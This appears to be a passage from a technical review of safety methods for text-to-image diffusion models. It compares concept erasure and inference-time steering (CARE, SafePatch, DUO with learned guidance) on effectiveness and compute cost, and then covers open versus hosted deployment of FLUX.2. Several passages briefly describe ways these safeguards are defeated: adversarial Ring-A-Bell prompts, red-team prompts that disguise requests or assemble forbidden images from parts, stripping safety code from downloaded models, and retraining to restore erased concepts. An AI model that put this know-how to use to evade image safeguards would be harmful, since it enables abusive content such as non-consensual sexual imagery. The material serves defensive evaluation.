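The direction for one concept can contain parts of others, which is why RASteer corrects its steering vectors. For example, the direction for Bruce Lee includes much of what all faces have in common. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) try to separate the target concept from these shared features with a method called CARE. It is a form of steering, because it works during generation and doesn't change the model's weights, although they call it concept erasure.

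CARE builds on an earlier method, AdaVD, which edits the values that each token contributes in cross-attention. AdaVD records the value vector $t$ for the target and subtracts whatever part of a prompt's vector $v$ lies along it. CARE also records the vectors of a few concepts to keep, six by default, as the rows of a matrix $B$. It then subtracts along a corrected direction $d$:

$$d=\Big(\frac1M B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t,\qquad v'=v-\delta\,\frac{\langle d,v\rangle}{\langle d,d\rangle}\,d$$

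$M$ is the number of kept concepts, and $\delta$ is a gate that is close to zero when $v$ doesn't resemble the target. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts use heavily. The constant $\gamma$ controls how much these parts shrink. When $\gamma$ is very large, the method reduces to AdaVD.

For example, if the target is at $(0.8,0.6)$, the one kept concept is at $(0,1)$, and $\gamma=0.2$, then the matrix in brackets has 0.2 and 1.2 on its diagonal. This makes $d$ equal to $(4,0.5)$, which points almost entirely along the first axis. With the gate fully open, the target becomes about $(-0.06,0.49)$. Almost nothing is left of its component along the first axis, which the kept concept doesn't share, but most of the shared component along the second axis remains. The kept concept moves by only 0.12, compared with 0.6 if we subtracted along $t$ itself.

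Upman and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A lower CLIP score for the removed person means better removal, and FID measures how far pictures of other people have moved from the unedited model's. When Bruce Lee was removed, CARE lowered his CLIP score from 30.8 to 18.4, and AdaVD lowered it to 20.7. The FID for Tom Cruise was 5.9 with CARE, 13.1 with AdaVD and 71.2 with MACE.

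The FID gap between steering and MACE probably exaggerates the difference in image quality. Steering with a closed gate reproduces nearly the same picture from the same noise. A retrained model may produce a different but equally good picture of Tom Cruise, and FID would count that as a change.

CARE has trouble when the target and the kept concepts overlap too much. With Snoopy and Mickey Mouse as joint targets, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD. Choosing kept concepts that closely resemble the target also weakened the removal, and the removal failed altogether with $\gamma$ at 0.1 or below. All the targets were characters, painters and celebrities. Violence has no obvious equivalent of "a face in general" to protect, so these results are weak evidence of how CARE would handle it.

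### Safety in a separate module

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, leave the image model as it is and train a second network to correct it. Their SafePatch is a copy of the U-Net's first half, and the program adds its output to the ordinary prediction at each step:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)+S_\phi(z_t,t,c,s)$$

Here $c$ is the user's prompt and $s$ is a short instruction such as "Add clothes to the person". The added layers start at zero, so the module initially changes nothing. Training then pairs unsafe prompts with safe versions of the same scene and adjusts only $S_\phi$. It also uses ordinary captioned photographs so that the module learns to make no correction when none is needed.

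SafePatch reduced the harmful rate on I2P from 27% to 7%. Meng and colleagues write that the rival methods remain around 20%, but their own results show 12% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 11% for SafeGen, an erasure method, so SafePatch's lead is smaller than they claim. The lead is larger on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts. For violence, SafePatch reduced the rate from 96% to 24%, while none of the rivals got below 70%.

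The training prompts came from lexica.art, which is also the source of I2P, so the module may have had an advantage on that test.

The claim that SafePatch does not reduce quality is based on a CLIP score of 31.5, against 31.3 for the original model, and on similar results for FID and a measure of visual similarity. These results are encouraging, but scores of this kind did not reveal DES's problems with food. TIFA would be a better test of the claim.

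### Paying once or paying for every image

Erasure takes work before the model goes into use and then adds nothing. Steering takes little or no preparation but adds work to each image. Upman and colleagues reprint timings from AdaVD's developers for ten concepts on one Nvidia A40 graphics card:

| Method | Preparation (seconds) | Time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 10,410 | 0.9 |
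| MACE | 535 | 0.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0 | 1.4 |
| AdaVD | 4 | 1.8 |

CARE adds 1.2 seconds to AdaVD's preparation time and 0.7% to its time per image. Mansi and colleagues write that steering multiplies the time per image. In these measurements, steering adds between 56% and 100%, which is consistent with Safe Latent Diffusion making three predictions per step instead of two.

The number of images after which erasure becomes cheaper is

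$$N=\frac{\text{preparation time}}{\text{extra time per image}}$$

MACE takes less total computing time than Safe Latent Diffusion after 535 / 0.5 = 1,070 images, and Concept Ablation does after about 21,000. Someone who makes a few hundred pictures at home would save time by steering. A service that makes a million a day would need an extra 500,000 seconds of computing a day for Safe Latent Diffusion, enough to keep about six graphics cards running continuously. This ongoing expense is probably a small part of such a service's bill.

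Erasure methods differ widely in preparation time. Closed-form edits such as UCE and Double Projections take seconds, according to Zhang and colleagues, while methods that train can take hours. *GrOCE* (2025) reports that Concept Ablation took 8,529 seconds for ten concepts, almost nine-tenths of it spent making the training data, while SPEED took six seconds. Training against attacks takes the longest. *AEGIS* (2026) reports 31 hours for AdvUnlearn and one hour for ESD on the same GPU.

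Even for a single method, running time varies between tests. ESD took 11 minutes in Zhang and colleagues' test, an hour in *AEGIS*, and two and a half hours in Mansi and colleagues' test, even though the last used the most powerful GPU of the three. Mansi and colleagues' own method, TRuST, took 15 minutes in its faster version. It retrains only the cross-attention weights that most affect the concept, and selects them again after every update.

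Erasing many concepts together can take only slightly longer than erasing one. The method in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* took 6.0 minutes to erase one object from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.7 minutes to erase twenty together.

The amount of computation steering adds depends on how many extra predictions the method makes. The relative increase can be larger for newer models. FLUX.2 dev, for example, uses guidance distillation, which trains a model to produce the guided result in a single prediction, so adding even one prediction for a safety text would double the work at each step.

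### Guidance on a model that no longer knows the word

Erasure and steering can be used together, since only erasure changes the model's weights. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found that adding steering after erasure often helped little and sometimes made things worse.

Negative guidance relies on the difference that the word "nudity" makes to the model's prediction. After erasure, the model no longer responds to that word, so the difference no longer points to nudity. The model may still draw nudity from an unusual prompt, and the guidance then can't steer it away.

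With ESD, steering could even push the wrong way. In the earlier example, ESD at $\eta=1$ lowered the prediction for "nudity" from 0.30 to 0.10. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.20, the difference is now −0.10, so steering away from "nudity" raises the result towards the original 0.30. This follows from the formula, but Shin and colleagues didn't test ESD, and the effect may matter less in practice.

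They tested DUO, an erasure method that trains on pairs of unsafe and safe images. Their fix is to stop using words. They take harmful images and search for a vector $c_*$ that makes the erased model good at denoising them:

$$c_*=\arg\min_c\;\mathbb E\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

The weights stay fixed, and only $c$ changes. This is Textual Inversion, the technique that brought erased concepts back in Lu and colleagues' tests. Here the defence uses it to find a vector that still leads to nudity, and the guidance then steers away from what that vector represents. For nudity, Shin and colleagues used 77 images, and the search took about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

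The table gives harmful rates in per cent. The nudity test uses 95 adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, and the violence test uses 150 prompts from I2P. The setting $\beta$ controls how close DUO's training keeps the model to the original, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger erasure.

| Harm and setting | DUO alone | Safe Latent Diffusion, words | Safe Latent Diffusion, learned vector | SAFREE, words | SAFREE, learned vector |
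|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, β = 250 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| Nudity, β = 500 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 15.8 | 3.2 |
| Nudity, β = 1000 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 1.1 | 31.6 | 4.2 |
| Nudity, β = 2000 | 55.8 | 51.6 | 6.3 | 43.2 | 5.3 |
| Violence, β = 250 | 39.3 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 26.0 |
| Violence, β = 500 | 24.7 | 22.7 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Violence, β = 1000 | 38.7 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 5.3 |
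| Violence, β = 2000 | 81.3 | 42.0 | 24.0 | 42.7 | 16.7 |

The paper's title overstates the problem. For violence, written terms cut the rate by half when the erasure was weak, and by more than a third at the next setting. This fits the explanation, because a lightly edited model still responds to the words. The weak results on nudity may also owe less to erasure than they seem to. Yousaf and colleagues found that Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting, the one used here, also did nothing against Ring-A-Bell on an unedited model, leaving the harmful rate at 98.1%.

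The learned vector helps in every row, but it also changes the images more. Shin and colleagues measured how similar each image was to the original model's, where 1 means identical. At $\beta=1000$ on nudity, similarity fell from 0.77 for DUO alone to 0.63 with Safe Latent Diffusion and the learned vector.

A fairer test compares the combination with stronger erasure alone. For nudity, DUO alone at $\beta=500$ had a harmful rate of 7.4% and a similarity of 0.70. The weakest erasure plus Safe Latent Diffusion with the learned vector had 6.3% and 0.71, and the difference in harmful rate amounts to one image. For violence, the combination was clearly better. At $\beta=1000$ it had a harmful rate of 12.0% and a similarity of 0.69, while the lowest rate for DUO alone was 24.7%, with a similarity of 0.63.

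Steering can be combined with erasure, at least with this erasure method, but the steering vector has to be fitted to the erased model. The fit doesn't have to be exact, since a vector found at $\beta=500$ also worked at the other settings, with nudity rates between 0% and 9.5%. Each harm still needs its own set of harmful images.

Steering that doesn't depend on how the model responds to a word might avoid the problem altogether. The Safe Denoiser, for example, computes its adjustment from stored images, which erasure doesn't change. It would be worth testing on an erased model.

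### Downloaded models and hosted services

Steering is easy to defeat in a model that anyone can download, because a user can leave out the safety code. SafePatch has the same weakness because its module is separate by design. *Obliviate* gives this weakness as the main reason to prefer erasure, whose changes are saved in the model file.

Erasure doesn't make a downloaded model permanently safe, because a few minutes of retraining can restore an erased concept. Some methods may be harder to undo than others. Mansi and colleagues erased nudity from a model, then retrained it on 349 nude images for 30 steps, and its rate of harmful output rose only from 0.27% to 0.38%. But 30 steps is very little retraining, and a determined user would likely do more.

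A company that hosts its model can use steering because users can't switch it off. If a new kind of harm appears, the company can add a term to the safety text and deploy it the same day. It could also edit the weights in seconds with a closed-form method, but it would want to test the edited model before replacing the old one. A change to the safety text also needs testing, because some terms interfere badly with others, but it is easier to undo.

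### What one developer does

Black Forest Labs offers its FLUX models both as downloads and through a hosted service. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes measures at nearly every point where a developer can intervene. The company filters pornography and known child abuse material out of the training data, then fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. It doesn't name the fine-tuning technique, but *Obliviate* cites FLUX.2 as a case of concept erasure in a leading model. Filters also check inputs and outputs. *Capable, Open, and Safe* doesn't list steering among the measures.

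The suppression in the weights concentrates on sexual images of real people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. The filters on the hosted service handle hate, violence, gore and self-harm instead. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the documentation for the largest downloadable version, customers can adjust the filters for categories such as gore to suit their own uses. That would be impossible if the company had erased gore from the weights.

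An outside firm, Cinder, tested the models for the company with about 3,800 prompts, and people judged the images. Some prompts disguised the request, and others tried to assemble a forbidden image from harmless parts. The fine-tuning removed 77% to 98% of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions, and the released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular downloadable models. The company published the comparison relative to the worst model, so it is hard to tell how often FLUX.2 still fails. The tests covered only the two harms the fine-tuning targeted.

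The FLUX.2 dev licence requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or manual review, and Black Forest Labs says it may check at random. The smallest versions have an Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use a model for. In its documentation for one of them, *flux.2-klein-4b*, NVIDIA advises users to add their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. Black Forest Labs expects these small models to be the most widely used on home computers, so protection there depends mostly on the weights. The small models also had the fewest vulnerabilities in Cinder's tests.

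Cinder's evaluation didn't measure what happens when someone retrains the model. Black Forest Labs expects its fine-tuning to make this harder, but acknowledges that it can't withdraw every copy if someone finds a weakness after release. It can then only ask websites and businesses to take down misused versions, and rely on platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai to remove add-ons that bring the suppressed content back.
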